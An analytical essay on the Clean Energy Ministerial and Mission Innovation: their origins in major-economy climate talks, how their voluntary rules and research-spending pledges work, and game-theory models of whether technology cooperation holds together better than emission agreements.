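# The Clean Energy Ministerial and Mission Innovation: Does Shared Technical Work Outlast Emission Pledges?

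## How energy technology cooperation grew out of major-economy climate talks

The Clean Energy Ministerial and Mission Innovation are international forums in which the governments of large economies cooperate on energy technology. Ministers from 24 governments met in Washington in July 2010 for the first Clean Energy Ministerial, and twenty countries launched Mission Innovation in Paris in November 2015. Neither forum sets limits on greenhouse gas emissions. They divide the work by stage. When the two met together in 2017, Mission Innovation said that it focuses on research for future technologies, while the Ministerial spreads those already available.

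Research, development and demonstration (RD&D) is work on a technology up to its first full-scale trials, such as a government-funded laboratory test of a new battery chemistry. Deployment means putting an existing technology into wide use, for example through government subsidies for charging stations.

### Emission pledges and the case for a small group

Both forums developed alongside an older effort to get governments to pledge to limit or cut their greenhouse gas emissions. The Kyoto Protocol, drafted in 1997 and in force from 2005, capped the emissions of the largest historic emitters and let countries that exceeded their caps buy units from countries that stayed under theirs. China and other fast-growing economies had no caps. The United States never ratified the treaty, and many countries that did ratify it missed their targets. A UN conference in Copenhagen in December 2009 was supposed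 to agree on a successor but failed to do so. In Paris in 2015, governments agreed that each country would write its own climate plan and strengthen it over time. The United States has since left that agreement twice. Shortly before the Paris conference, Falkner (2015) described Kyoto as the only legally binding treaty with specific emission targets so far and judged it ineffective.

The UN climate talks still run into trouble. COP31, held in Antalya, Turkey, ended in November 2026 without a final deal after the European Union and others rejected the last proposal, according to Euronews' *COP31 climate talks fail after EU and others reject final deal proposal* (2026). Negotiators had gone nearly 48 hours past the scheduled close, and The New Indian Express' *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026) attributed the failure to divisions over fossil fuels and climate science.

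The case for a smaller group is mostly that a few countries produce most emissions. In *Minilateralism*, a June 2009 essay for *Foreign Policy*, Moisés Naím proposed giving up on agreement among nearly 200 countries and inviting the "smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact". For climate he put that number at about 20, since the top 20 polluters produced 75 percent of the world's greenhouse gases. Naím expected the countries left out to call this undemocratic, and answered that any deal should stay open to those willing to accept its terms later.

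Naím still had deals in mind, though, and even a group of 20 countries would have to negotiate who cuts emissions by how much. The Clean Energy Ministerial would both shrink the group and change the subject to energy technology. This makes it harder to draw lessons from its record, because either change could have contributed to a success.

### From the Major Economies Forum to Washington

George W. Bush's administration began a series of meetings among major economies in 2007. In a letter to the president of South Africa on 20 March 2009, Barack Obama proposed to "build on and advance" that process (White House, 2009). Eight days later he announced the Major Economies Forum on Energy and Climate (MEF). Its 17 members were Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Korea, Mexico, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European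 Union. Obama said that July that together they produced more than three-quarters of the world's carbon pollution.

The White House's *President Obama Announces Launch of the Major Economies Forum* (2009) lists exploring joint ventures in clean energy last among the MEF's purposes, after candid dialogue and political leadership for a good outcome at Copenhagen. Officials met in Paris in May to "inform and complement" the UN negotiations, according to the State Department's *Second Preparatory Meeting of the Major Economies Forum on Energy and Climate* (2009). But the technology track had already started by then. At the April meeting in Washington, US energy secretary Steven Chu spoke about the technologies and policies that a clean energy economy would need, Australia discussed carbon capture, and India discussed energy efficiency. Participants remarked on the forum's potential to support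 new technologies, according to IISD's *UN Participates in Preparatory Meeting of Major Economies Forum*.

The 17 leaders met in L'Aquila, Italy, on 9 July 2009. They accepted the scientific view that warming ought not to exceed 2°C, but could not agree on how much global emissions should fall by 2050 to meet that limit, and promised to work on a figure before Copenhagen. They also set up a Global Partnership on technology and undertook to raise public investment in RD&D "with a view to doubling such investments by 2015" (White House, *Declaration of the Leaders the Major Economies Forum on Energy and Climate*, 2009). They could therefore agree on an amount and a date for spending but not for emissions cuts. A government can keep a spending pledge in full without any technology getting better or any emissions falling.

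The leaders also divided the technologies among lead countries, which were due to report on action plans by 15 November. Ten Technology Action Plans came out on 14 December, during the Copenhagen conference. Each estimated how much a technology could reduce emissions, described the policies that had worked best, and offered what the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the plans called a "menu" of actions for countries to take alone or together. In *Comments on Major Economies Forum Announcement*, the climate think tank E3G called for firmer measures. It wanted negotiators to create institutions at Copenhagen to carry out the plans, and the major economies to double public RD&D spending by 2012 and quadruple it by 2020.

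On the same day, Chu invited energy ministers from the MEF and other countries to a first Clean Energy Ministerial in Washington the following year. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2009) is dated 14 December, four days before the Copenhagen conference was due to end, yet two of the better-known accounts present the Ministerial as a response to the conference's failure. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, wrote in August 2010 that Chu had issued the invitation to salvage the MEF's efforts after the conference produced no new climate plan. *The History and Future of the Clean Energy Ministerial* (Sandalow, 2016) also says that the Ministerial emerged from the gloom after Copenhagen. But Sandalow himself suggested the Ministerial to Chu, by his own account in his first months at the Energy Department in 2009, and Chu agreed on the condition that it would "make a real difference".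 The planners meant the Ministerial to run alongside a climate treaty, and people began to expect more of it when no treaty was agreed.

### The eleven initiatives

The meeting on 19 and 20 July 2010 had one closed day for ministers and one public day, and drew over 600 participants. IISD (2010) still described it as part of the MEF. The 24 governments launched eleven initiatives: five on energy efficiency, four on clean energy supply and two on access to energy. The Department of Energy's *Press Fact Sheet* presented these as building on the Technology Action Plans, which is true of about half of them. Eight of the ten plans have a recognisable successor among the initiatives, though sometimes two plans share one.

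| Technology Action Plan (lead countries) | Closest initiative of July 2010 | Governments taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Smart grid (Italy, Korea) | International Smart Grid Action Network | 15 |
| Carbon capture, use and storage (Australia, UK) | Carbon Capture, Use and Storage Action Group | 13 |
| Building efficiency; industrial efficiency (US for both) | Global Superior Energy Performance Partnership | 10 |
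| Advanced vehicles (Canada) | Electric Vehicles Initiative | 9 |
| Solar (Germany, Spain); wind (Germany, Denmark, Spain) | Multilateral Solar and Wind Working Group | 4 |
| Bioenergy (Brazil, Italy) | Multilateral Bioenergy Working Group | 3 |
| High-efficiency coal (India, Japan) | none | – |
| Marine energy (France) | none | – |

The other five initiatives had no plan of their own. They covered efficient appliances, policy advice for developing countries, hydropower, solar lanterns for people without grid electricity, and women's careers in clean energy. Chu had already announced the appliance and lantern programmes at Copenhagen, as parts of a separate US-led package for developing countries, so the Washington meeting was their second launch. Italy had transferred the first $10 million for the lanterns.

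Governments chose which initiatives to join, so participation varied widely. The United States joined eight, India four and China three. Russia, Indonesia and Finland sent delegations but had joined none by the close of the meeting. Canada had led the action plan on advanced vehicles but is not listed among the founders of the Electric Vehicles Initiative.

### "Plan B"

A month later the Carnegie Endowment argued that the eleven initiatives, "although not their original intent", might be the best available Plan B to follow Kyoto. Countries would use a portfolio of energy-saving and emission-cutting measures to reach, without caps, a total similar to the one they would reach under Kyoto's declining caps. Much of Carnegie's optimism came from the mood of the meeting, where nobody claimed that rich countries had caused the problem and should pay for it, or replied that developing countries'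 emissions were growing too fast. Carnegie also liked the level of detail in several initiatives, and that an OPEC member, the United Arab Emirates, had offered to host the next meeting.

Carnegie had its own doubts about the initiatives. They left out residential buildings, where it saw the largest opportunity for savings in the buildings sector, and most transport other than electric cars. The plan for cleaning up or closing old coal plants had received little attention. Carnegie also called the record of high-profile energy events "not reassuring", because senior officials return to more urgent business and researchers continue with their existing work.

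Plan B looks weaker on the numbers than it did in Carnegie's assessment. The Department of Energy's main claim was that the initiatives would spare the world more than 500 mid-sized power plants by 2030. (Its fact sheet credits this saving to all eleven initiatives in the opening paragraph but to the five efficiency initiatives further down.) Scientific American's *Can International Clean Energy Efforts Aid Climate Fight?* converted the claim into about 1,500 terawatt-hours of electricity and compared it with the growth in supply that the International Energy Agency (IEA) then expected by 2030, more than 14,000 terawatt-hours. By the organisers' own estimate, the initiatives would have offset around a tenth of that growth if every programme had reached its full potential. That would have been useful, but far from enough to replace caps. Matt Todaro of the Climate Action Network, a coalition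 of campaign groups, considered the projects soft because they lacked milestones. For example, the carbon capture group planned new storage atlases, but it was unclear who had to draw them or by when.

The head of India's delegation, Montek Singh Ahluwalia, rejected the premise, telling reporters that the meeting "has nothing to do with international negotiations". India had set its own efficiency goals, would pursue them "with or without international support", and wanted to learn from others doing the same. This explains rather well why a government that had resisted binding carbon targets could join four initiatives in two days, because they required only what it had already decided to do. It also means that some of the savings would have happened without the initiatives, while a substitute for Kyoto would need to produce additional savings.

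### Mission Innovation

Mission Innovation began five years later, on 30 November 2015, the opening day of the Paris conference. In its *Joint Launch Statement* (2015), each of the twenty founding countries undertook to "seek to double" its government spending on clean energy research and development over five years. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015) put the twenty countries' share of such spending worldwide at over 80 percent, and American spending at more than $5 billion. The Breakthrough Energy Coalition, a group of 28 private investors led by Bill Gates, announced at the same time that it would invest in young companies coming out of the members' research programmes.

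Mission Innovation is less closely tied to the MEF than the Ministerial is, since the Ministerial took its first invitation list and much of its agenda from the MEF. Mission Innovation's launch statement does not mention the MEF, and the two are linked mainly by shared membership. Fourteen of the 17 MEF members were among Mission Innovation's twenty founders; the exceptions were Russia, South Africa and the European Union, which joined in 2016. All the founders except Chile and Saudi Arabia had attended the Washington meeting of 2010. Mission Innovation's members met alongside the seventh Ministerial in San Francisco in 2016, and the two forums met together again in Busan, Korea, in August 2025, according to Mission Innovation's *MI-10* page. The IEA (2026) has announced that it and Germany plan to host both in Paris in 2027.

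The idea of a large joint research push was already circulating by 2015. That June, the World Economic Forum's *Why we need a Global Apollo Programme to tackle climate change* (2015) argued that countries could deliver on their climate promises only if clean energy became cheap enough to beat fossil fuels without subsidy, and that this required a major concerted effort in RD&D. It is hard to establish whether Mission Innovation grew out of that proposal. L'Aquila is a more awkward precedent, because most of the same governments had aimed there to double the same kind of spending by 2015. In 2015 they set a new five-year timetable, and the launch statement contains no account of what had happened to the earlier goal.

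### What it would mean to outlast a pledge

The L'Aquila doubling pledge shows why "lasting" needs three separate meanings. A body lasts if its members still meet, a commitment lasts if the promise is still in force, and an effect lasts if the change that the cooperation brought about persists. An efficiency standard, for example, can persist once a country has written it into law, whatever happens to the forum where officials first discussed it. Governments can go on meeting for years after a promise has lapsed. By the test of meetings alone, the UN climate talks, which held their thirty-first conference in Antalya, are as durable as any body discussed here.

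Whether technical cooperation outlasts promises to cut emissions is three questions, and the answers may differ. Some of the same governments now have to decide how to deal with each other over artificial intelligence, where binding limits look at least as hard to negotiate as emission caps. Joint research on AI safety, meaning work on getting AI systems to do what people intend and on detecting when they do not, could look like an easier place to start, much as smart grids and efficient televisions did in 2010. The same three questions would apply to whether that research lasted longer than the limits.

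## What members agree to do in each forum

The Clean Energy Ministerial ran on informal understandings for its first six years. Its members first put their arrangements in writing in June 2016, when they adopted the Framework for the Clean Energy Ministerial in San Francisco. The Council of the European Union's *Commission Decision on the endorsement on behalf of the European Union* (2016) contains the draft that went to that meeting. The draft has twelve sections, and its final clause rules out "any legally binding obligations" between members.

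Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, chaired the meeting and stressed that the text would add structure to ensure the forum lasted, without binding anyone. Eight governments spoke in favour, according to IISD's *Summary report, 1–2 June 2016* (2016). Australia abstained because it had an election coming, and Russia asked for a few days to consult at home. Moniz then announced a general consensus, subject to confirmation by a few countries.

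### How the Ministerial runs

The ministers set priorities at an annual meeting, and the one in Busan in August 2025 was the sixteenth in sixteen years. The host government pays for the venue and chairs the meeting with the next year's host. Afterwards the two chairs issue a summary in their own names. Only a statement on behalf of all members needs everyone's consent, which under the Framework means that nobody objects. Disputes over wording are therefore much less of a threat to the Ministerial than to the UN climate talks, whose main purpose is to negotiate a text. A dispute over that text can leave a conference without the agreement it was meant to reach, as in Copenhagen in 2009.

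Senior officials, known as sherpas, hold a separate preparatory meeting. The June 2026 meeting in Brussels drew nearly 300 participants from more than 25 countries, according to the Clean Energy Ministerial's *2026 CEM Senior Officials' Meeting Key Takeaways* (2026).

Most of the work goes on between meetings, in workstreams that members join by choice. A new initiative needs at least three member governments, a detailed work plan with tangible expected outcomes, and enough resources to carry it out, but it does not need the other members' approval. The two initiatives announced in Busan, on clean cooking and geothermal energy, each had exactly three founding governments, the minimum, according to Clean Energy Ministerial (2025). The United States led both. The IEA coordinates six of the 20 current workstreams, according to its *Clean Energy Ministerial* page.

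Workstreams are either initiatives, which bring officials and experts together for three years or more, or campaigns, which are public pushes towards a specific goal and usually last a year or two. The Clean Energy Ministerial's *Advancing Clean Energy Together* (2024) lists events, followers, signatories and commitments as measures of a campaign's success, and such things as expert meetings, reports, joint projects and better-aligned regulation as measures of an initiative's. Neither list includes the amount of clean energy installed.

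Under the Framework, an initiative older than three years continues only if the ministers taking part reconfirm their support every year. Initiatives should also regularly assess themselves and then have the results checked by a panel of non-governmental experts nominated by members.

A steering committee, which ministers set up in 2015, guides the forum between meetings. The 2016 draft called for six to eight member governments, serving two-year terms and deciding by consensus, with automatic seats for the next two hosts. The committee has since grown, and Clean Energy Ministerial's *Who we are* puts the number at ten but lists eleven, including China and the United States. The committee can recommend, review and invite, but anything that affects every member goes to the ministers.

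The secretariat is also small, with ten people listed on its staff page. The Framework describes it as "not an independent implementing entity". It organises meetings, handles communications and keeps the workstreams in touch with the ministers. Members agreed in San Francisco to place it at the IEA in Paris, which says it has hosted the secretariat since 2018. The choice was slightly awkward because China, India and Brazil belong to the Ministerial but are not full members of the IEA. During the discussion, Brazil remarked that energy challenges had changed considerably since the agency was founded in the 1970s.

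### Targets, penalties and dues

The Framework sets no targets for members. Under it, the forum should help them reach their "self-determined clean energy goals" and encourage them to raise those goals over time. Some campaigns do have numerical targets, but these apply only to the governments that volunteered for them. The Global Lighting Challenge aimed to distribute 10 billion efficient light bulbs. EV30@30 aimed for electric vehicles to make up at least 30 percent of new vehicle sales by 2030, and 13 countries joined it, according to the IEA's *Clean Energy Ministerial* page on finished workstreams.

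The closest thing to a penalty is a rule on absence. The forum may treat a government as having left if neither its minister nor a deputy minister attends the annual meeting two years in a row and it takes no active part in any workstream. The steering committee must talk to the government first. A country could therefore keep its seat indefinitely by sending a deputy minister every other year and doing nothing else, so the number of members is weak evidence of commitment.

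To join, a government has to show that it has participated actively in at least two workstreams for at least a year, and explain how it would add to a group of the "largest and most forward-leaning economies". Any member can object. A member can leave by giving 90 days' written notice.

Contributions are voluntary too. The Framework "encouraged" members to give money to the secretariat, particular workstreams and a central trust fund, or to lend staff and host workshops instead. Nine of the 24 members promised to fund the secretariat's first three years, according to the White House's *U.S. Hosts World's Energy Ministers to Scale Up Clean Energy* (2016): Canada, China, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Japan, Norway, Sweden and the United States. China wanted to see a budget before paying $600,000. Mexico offered a member of staff. Germany, France, India and the United Kingdom were not among the nine.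 The rules do not bar members that have paid nothing from using the secretariat.

### One workstream from proposal to "graduation"

The Investment and Finance Initiative shows what an ordinary workstream amounts to. The idea goes back at least to 2014, when ministers meeting in Seoul agreed to explore work on clean energy finance. Denmark launched the initiative four years later, during the week of the 2018 ministerial. Several international organisations backed it in a joint communiqué at an investment forum in Copenhagen on 22 May, as described in the Danish Ministry of Climate, Energy and Utilities' *International organisations support Denmark and major economies’ push for clean energy investment*. It was one of eight new areas of work that the Clean Energy Ministerial announced at that meeting. (The forum's 2024 presentation puts the launch in Beijing in 2017, probably by mistake.)

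Its purpose was to help energy ministries write policies that would attract investment, mostly from private sources. Officials would exchange experience, and the initiative would produce analysis and tools and find partners to help countries that asked for advice. The programme for the IEA's *WEI Launch Event*, a presentation of the agency's report on world energy investment, lists Denmark and Germany as the initiative's lead countries, but the IEA did much of the organising. According to the IEA's *CEM11 Investment Agenda*, the agency helped run an investment event at the 2020 ministerial through one of its programmes for emerging economies, which had EU funding.

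The Clean Energy Ministerial's *Investment And Finance Initiative* page lists five outputs:

- a joint communiqué (2018)
- a survey of facilities that prepare clean energy projects for investors (2018)
- a side event at the UN climate conference, COP24
- a workshop on financing energy efficiency, which the European Commission hosted (2019)
- a webinar on the IEA's investment report (2019)

The initiative "graduated" in Busan in August 2025. In its announcement, the Clean Energy Ministerial said the initiative had successfully supported member countries in all three of its areas of work, but did not name any country it had helped, policy that had changed or amount invested. Its advice may still have influenced a ministry, but readers can't tell from the announcement, even though the Framework had asked for tangible outcomes and independent reviews.

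The 2016 draft does not mention graduation, and the term has been applied to workstreams that ended in different ways. A campaign on flexible power systems graduated in 2022, and its work passed to the smart grid network, one of the original eleven initiatives. The Biofuture Campaign graduated in 2024, although its signatories aimed to replace 10 percent of the fossil carbon in certain fuels and products by 2030. Graduation is therefore poor evidence that a workstream reached its goal. It does let governments close a programme without calling it a failure, which probably makes it easier to start the next one.

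### The pledge to "seek to double"

Mission Innovation's pledge to double "governmental and/or state-directed" research spending over five years was much more specific than anything in the Framework. In the 2015 launch statement, countries "commit" to publishing information on their research every year and to working closely with private investors. But the wording is weaker for the doubling itself, which they only "seek", and for joint research, which they "may" pursue with each other.

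The statement gave no starting figure and did not define clean energy. At Mission Innovation's first ministerial, on 2 June 2016, ministers reported that the 21 members, which by then included the European Union, were spending about $15 billion a year and would seek to reach around $30 billion by 2021 (Mission Innovation, 2016).

The White House acknowledged an earlier estimate of $10 billion for the baseline, the starting figure from which members would count progress. The baseline had therefore grown by half within about six months, before the pledge could have had much effect. The EU's arrival explains some of the increase, but the American figure had also risen, from "more than $5 billion" at the launch to $6.4 billion, which was over 40 percent of the new total.

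Some countries promised to more than double their spending. Indonesia's energy minister said his government would raise its research budget ninefold, and Mexico's promised to quadruple spending, with up to $310 million. Moniz replied, "That's a challenge to everyone else now" (Harvey, 2016, *Mission Innovation Kick Off Hosts New Announcements, Increased Ambition*).

Moniz could not guarantee the money, because Congress controls the American research budget. The Senate's energy spending bill had already left out most of the extra money the administration wanted for Mission Innovation. Dianne Feinstein, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee responsible, said she would have liked to fund the $800 million proposal but could not fit it into the allocation. "Seek to double" was probably as much as the administration could honestly promise.

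### Each member's own baseline

Members also decided for themselves what to count, since "baselines are determined independently by each member", according to Mission Innovation (2019), a collection of national reports. Australia counted research and development but not demonstration, which gave it a baseline of $80.1 million. During the same period it put 50 million Australian dollars into a pilot project for shipping hydrogen to Japan, which it classed as demonstration in its report.

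For its baseline, Austria counted only the flagship projects in two national research programmes, whose funding averaged about €16 million ($18.9 million) a year over 2014 to 2016. A year later it reported $35.9 million, nearly double. In a review of its first phase, Mission Innovation (2021) noted that several other members left nuclear power or carbon capture out of their baselines. Its secretariat compared figures for eight members that also reported to the IEA and found that the spending they counted for Mission Innovation was at most 70 percent of their public energy research budgets.

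A narrow baseline makes doubling easier. Suppose a government spends 100 a year on energy research and counts 40 of it. It can double the 40 to 80 by moving money from the other 60, without raising the total. This works for any baseline of half the budget or less. With a baseline of 70, the government would need at least 40 of new money, because only 30 lies outside the baseline. There is no sign that any member set out to double its baseline by shifting money, but the annual tables would not have revealed it, because they tracked only the spending that members had chosen to count.

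Letting members choose their own definitions was arguably reasonable. Governments disagree about whether nuclear power or carbon capture deserves public money, and a common definition would have required the kind of bargaining the forum existed to avoid. The drawback is that "doubling" meant something different in each country, so the $15 billion total combines figures that aren't comparable.

### Annual reports and Innovation Challenges

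Members sent in their spending figures and a description of their research plans before each ministerial, and Mission Innovation published them together. The 2019 edition covers 24 members and divides spending into categories such as renewables, energy efficiency and nuclear. All the data came from the members, and a zero in the tables could mean that a government had spent nothing or that it had not sent a number.

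According to Mission Innovation, several governments shared their research spending in an international programme of this kind for the first time. But only 18 members supplied figures in 2020, and their baselines added up to $8.1 billion, a little over half of the original $15 billion. Members had started to break even their firmer promise to report every year. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, complained in *Mission Innovation Phase 2* (2023) that Mission Innovation gives no sources for its data. The think tank's own count of the first phase falls far short of doubling.

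Members worked together in eight Innovation Challenges, on topics including smart grids, carbon capture, new materials, heating and cooling, and hydrogen. As in the Ministerial's workstreams, members chose which ones to join. Australia, Germany and the European Commission set up the hydrogen challenge, and its 17 members held regular conference calls and two workshops, in Berlin and Antwerp. They agreed on the outline of a platform for sharing lessons from the first large hydrogen projects, and the Commission then sought a contractor to build it. The group also chose topics for joint research and planned its first technical workshop, on hydrogen in the gas grid, for September 2019.

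Austria went further with a joint call for research proposals on energy storage, the most developed joint funding in the programme. The call used a platform that Europeans had already built for themselves, where 30 funding agencies from 23 countries cooperated. Austria invited the Innovation Challenges to help choose the research topics and bring partners together. Mission Innovation lists the call among the achievements of its first five years, along with a second one in 2020 on digital technology.

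### What replaced doubling in 2021

After the five years ended, the members approved a second phase on 31 May 2021. Mission Innovation (2021) sets out the new terms, which differ from those of the first phase on nearly every point.

| | Launch statement, 2015 | Second phase, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Public spending | "seek to double" over five years | seek to "sustain, and wherever possible increase" |
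| Stages covered | Research and development | Research, development and demonstration |
| Reporting | Yearly information on national research | A national innovation pathway, with reports on progress |
| Joint work | Countries "may" pursue joint research | A leadership role in a Mission or the Innovation Platform |
| Expert review | None mentioned | Technical Advisory Group |
| Review of the whole forum | None mentioned | After five years |

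A government can now meet the spending pledge by keeping its budget flat, because the pledge sets no target figure and no baseline. The earlier commitment to double spending ended while the forum continued, much as the L'Aquila pledge faded while many of the same governments went on meeting.

The new terms require more work in other respects. Missions are joint public-private programmes, each organised around one technology goal, such as making clean hydrogen cheaper. Each is supposed to push its technology to a tipping point in cost, performance or scale. The Innovation Platform analyses progress and shares knowledge. Every member must take a leading part in either a Mission or the Platform, whereas in the first phase a government could have doubled its budget without cooperating with anyone.

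Each member also writes a national innovation pathway, a plan that describes what research it needs until at least 2030 and how it will fill the gaps. Members decide how to measure the results. The Technical Advisory Group, a panel of independent experts, reviews the Missions every year. Its first annual review, presented in 2024, covered seven Missions, according to Mission Innovation's *MI's Technical Advisory Group completes first annual review of Missions* (2024). The group also advises on the national pathways, but members set their own ambitions.

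This change looks like a retreat if the main shortage was money. Public research budgets are one of the few things that a government can change directly and an outsider can count, and members dropped the spending target in the 2021 text. The change can also be defended, since doubling a budget does not guarantee better technology and a Mission at least has a technical goal. But members could have run Missions and kept the spending target.

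### Who belongs

The Clean Energy Ministerial has 29 members: 28 countries and the European Commission, which represents the EU. Twenty-four governments attended the first meeting, in Washington in 2010. Belgium came as a visitor, and the other 23, including Russia, are still members. Saudi Arabia joined in 2015, Chile in 2016, and the Netherlands, New Zealand, Poland and Portugal later. Another 26 countries, including Kenya, Argentina and Singapore, take part in workstreams without being members.

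Mission Innovation has had more turnover. The EU, the Netherlands and Finland joined in 2016, and Austria and Morocco followed, bringing the total to 25. Only 23 members signed up to the second phase, without Mexico and Indonesia, two founders whose ministers had promised to multiply their research budgets by four and nine. Spain joined later, according to Research Professional News' *European Commission also reaffirms EU’s commitment to Mission Innovation 2.0*, and the forum counted 24 governments in 2024. Mission Innovation's *Our members* now lists 22 countries and the European Commission, so one member has apparently left since.

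Mission Innovation asked its members for money and lost two of them, while the Clean Energy Ministerial asked for almost nothing and kept its members. Two departures are weak evidence that the request for money drove members away, since a change of government or a tight budget could explain either one. The Ministerial's rules also make it hard for a member to lose its seat by accident.

### Budgets stay national

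Neither forum has a large research fund of its own. Under Mission Innovation's rules, each member "independently determines the best use" of its research money. Even the secretariat depends on the members. Mission Innovation's *Secretariat* page lists twelve people, eleven from member countries (including four from the United Kingdom and two from Canada) and one from the International Renewable Energy Agency. The biggest fund among the first-phase achievements is Breakthrough Energy Ventures Europe, a pilot that invests in companies. Its €100 million is less than one percent of members' annual research spending at the time.

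The Ministerial's trust fund supports workstreams, and ministers approve its allocation each year. Individual contributions on record from 2016 are small, in the hundreds of thousands of dollars for the secretariat and up to about $1 million for a centre that advises countries on energy policy.

The White House announced in San Francisco that governments, companies and other organisations were committing more than $1.5 billion through the Ministerial. The same announcement included plans by Honeywell and Ingersoll Rand, two manufacturers of cooling equipment and refrigerants, to spend nearly $900 million and $500 million respectively on their own products. If the total includes these plans, all the other commitments made up only a small part of it.

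Members mostly coordinate work they already fund. Joanna Drake of the European Commission, the chair of Mission Innovation's steering committee, described a new cooperation agreement between its members and other research funders as "aligning our resources" (DUT Partnership, 2026). A government that leaves either forum therefore withdraws its own staff, contributions and programmes, while the others can continue theirs, and it has no large investment in a common fund to lose.

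## What models of cooperation predict

Economists use game theory to predict which international agreements will hold, assuming that each government pursues its own interest and expects the others to do the same. Five of the six papers that matter most here were circulating before the first Clean Energy Ministerial met in 2010, so their models could not have been fitted to its record.

### Ten states and two projects

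In a simple model, ten identical states can each cut emissions by one unit. A cut costs the state that makes it 4 and gives each of the ten states a benefit of 1. The ten together gain 6 from each cut, but the state that makes it loses 3. If all ten cut, each gains 6, but a state that did not cut while the other nine did would gain 9. Each state is 3 better off not cutting, however many others cut, so none of them cuts and they all end up with nothing. Benefiting from others' cuts without making one is called free riding.

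The same states could instead share a research project. It costs 10, the participants split the bill equally, and the results are worth 2 to each state that can use them. When all ten take part, each pays 1 and comes out 1 ahead. If the benefit is excludable, meaning that only participants get the results, a state that leaves saves 1 but loses 2, so nobody leaves. If the results leak to everyone, a state that leaves keeps the 2 and pays nothing, so it gains 1 by leaving, and the pact begins to lose members.

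| States taking part | Each one's share of the cost | Each one's net gain | Gain to an outsider if results leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| 8 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 6 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.50 | –0.50 | 0, because the four drop the project |

States stop leaving once five members remain. Each of the five pays 2 for research worth 2 to it, and if one left, the other four would give up and the leaver would lose the results too. The research still gets done and all ten states still use it, but the five members pay for everything and would stop if the cost rose at all. A research pact whose results are available to non-members can therefore lose half its members without losing any output, whereas an emission pact loses a state's cuts whenever that state leaves.

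### Tying research to emission cuts

If excludable research holds a group together and emission cuts don't, states could link the two. Carraro and Siniscalco (1995) model this in *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*. They call an agreement profitable if every member does better than with no cooperation at all, and stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. The emission pact among the ten states is profitable but unstable. Carraro and Siniscalco link such a pact to a research agreement that is both profitable and stable, so a state that refuses to cut its emissions also loses the joint research.

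With the numbers above, the package fails because a state that leaves gains 3 on emissions and loses only 1 on research. Staying would be the better choice only if the research results were worth more than 4 to each participant, over twice the original figure, and were available only to participants. Carraro and Siniscalco state the second condition in their 1997 review, *International Environmental Agreements*: linkage works when few of the benefits of innovation spill over to countries that have not signed. When research does spill across borders, states free ride on both each other's research and each other's emission cuts. Jaakkola and van der Ploeg call this double free riding in *Non-cooperative and Cooperative Climate Policies with Anticipated Breakthrough Technology*.

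Members must also be willing to keep a defector out. If one of the ten leaves, the other nine pay 1.11 each instead of 1, so they would save money by readmitting it to the research without asking for any emission cuts. Carraro and Siniscalco admit that credible threats are hard to design, because some countries may lose by carrying them out. They also find that members may prefer to turn away states that would like to join, because joint research gives members a competitive advantage that shrinks as more countries share it. Turning states away suits the research club but harms the climate, because the excluded states make no emission cuts.

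Neither the Ministerial nor Mission Innovation requires emission cuts as a condition of membership, so neither tests whether linkage works. Their records can still show whether members received benefits unavailable to outsiders. The Ministerial's rules suggest that members received few such benefits, since non-members can also join its workstreams.

### Why research leaves the adoption problem unsolved

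The research project in the example is worth 2 to each state only if that state can use the results to its own advantage. This is plausible for a cheaper battery, but carbon capture equipment adds to the cost of running a power station, and its main benefit is a safer climate for everyone.

Barrett (2006), in *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies*, concluded that a treaty built around technologies like this generally could not do better than one built around emission limits. Hoel and de Zeeuw (2009), in *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?*, set out the reasoning. Paying for the research may be the easier part. If the project needs a fixed sum and every contribution is essential, no state gains by withholding its share, because then nobody gets the technology. The free riding starts afterwards, when each state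 decides whether to install it. Where installation costs a state 4 and gives every state a benefit of 1, the state faces the same choice as it originally did about cutting emissions.

Barrett's exception is a technology with increasing returns, which becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. Suppose that each adopter in the ten-state example also gains 0.5 for every other state that adopts, perhaps because equipment gets cheaper or everyone's systems become compatible. The first adopter still loses 3. But once seven states have adopted, the eighth gains 0.5 by joining and the last two gain more, so nobody has to enforce adoption after that point. Barrett had earlier proposed in *Towards a Better Climate Treaty* that countries fund basic research together and then agree on technology standards, partly because such a treaty "does not require that compliance be enforced".

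His model for this was MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships. Limits on how much oil a tanker could discharge had worked badly since the 1950s. In 1978 governments began to require separate tanks for ballast water instead. Once enough major ports insisted on them, a ship without them had few places it could dock.

It is unclear how many energy technologies work like tankers. In *International technology-oriented agreements to address climate change*, de Coninck, Fischer and colleagues (2008) call Barrett's claim about climate technology "highly speculative". They note that a tipping point is very unlikely for something like carbon capture, which will always cost more than doing without it. Even where a tipping point exists, states have to reach it. In the example, none of the first six adopters gains until others follow, so a state will adopt early only if it expects others to do the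 same. Narita and Wagner, in *Expectation-Driven Climate Treaties with Breakthrough Technologies*, find that adoption of some technologies depends entirely on such expectations.

### When more research makes adoption cheaper

Hoel and de Zeeuw reach a more hopeful conclusion than Barrett by changing one main assumption. Barrett treats the cost of adoption as fixed, but in their model the cost falls as countries spend more on research. If the cost falls far enough, each country will install the technology for its own benefit.

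In their numerical example, 20 countries each gain 1 for every country that adopts, and the cost of adoption is 225 divided by total research spending. The outcomes below follow from their formulas.

| Arrangement | Total research spending | Cost of adoption per country | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 act as one | 67 | 3.35 | 13.29 |
| 16 form a pact | 60 | 3.75 | 10.00 |
| No pact, but all 20 invest equally | 225 | 1.00 | 7.75 |
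| 10 form a pact | 47 | 4.74 | 5.26 |

The pact of 16 is stable because the other 15 members would dissolve it if one left. They would get about 7.25 each if they carried on, but 7.75 if every country invested for itself. The leaver would then also get 7.75, less than the 8.5 it had as a member. While the pact holds, outsiders do best, with 16 each.

This result depends on Hoel and de Zeeuw's optimistic assumption that every country invests if there is no pact. Another possible outcome is that nobody invests. If the 15 remaining members expected that, they would keep the pact going, the leaver would collect 15 for free, and membership would shrink to ten. In this example, the same thing happens if the research needed to make adoption worthwhile for a single country costs more than 380.

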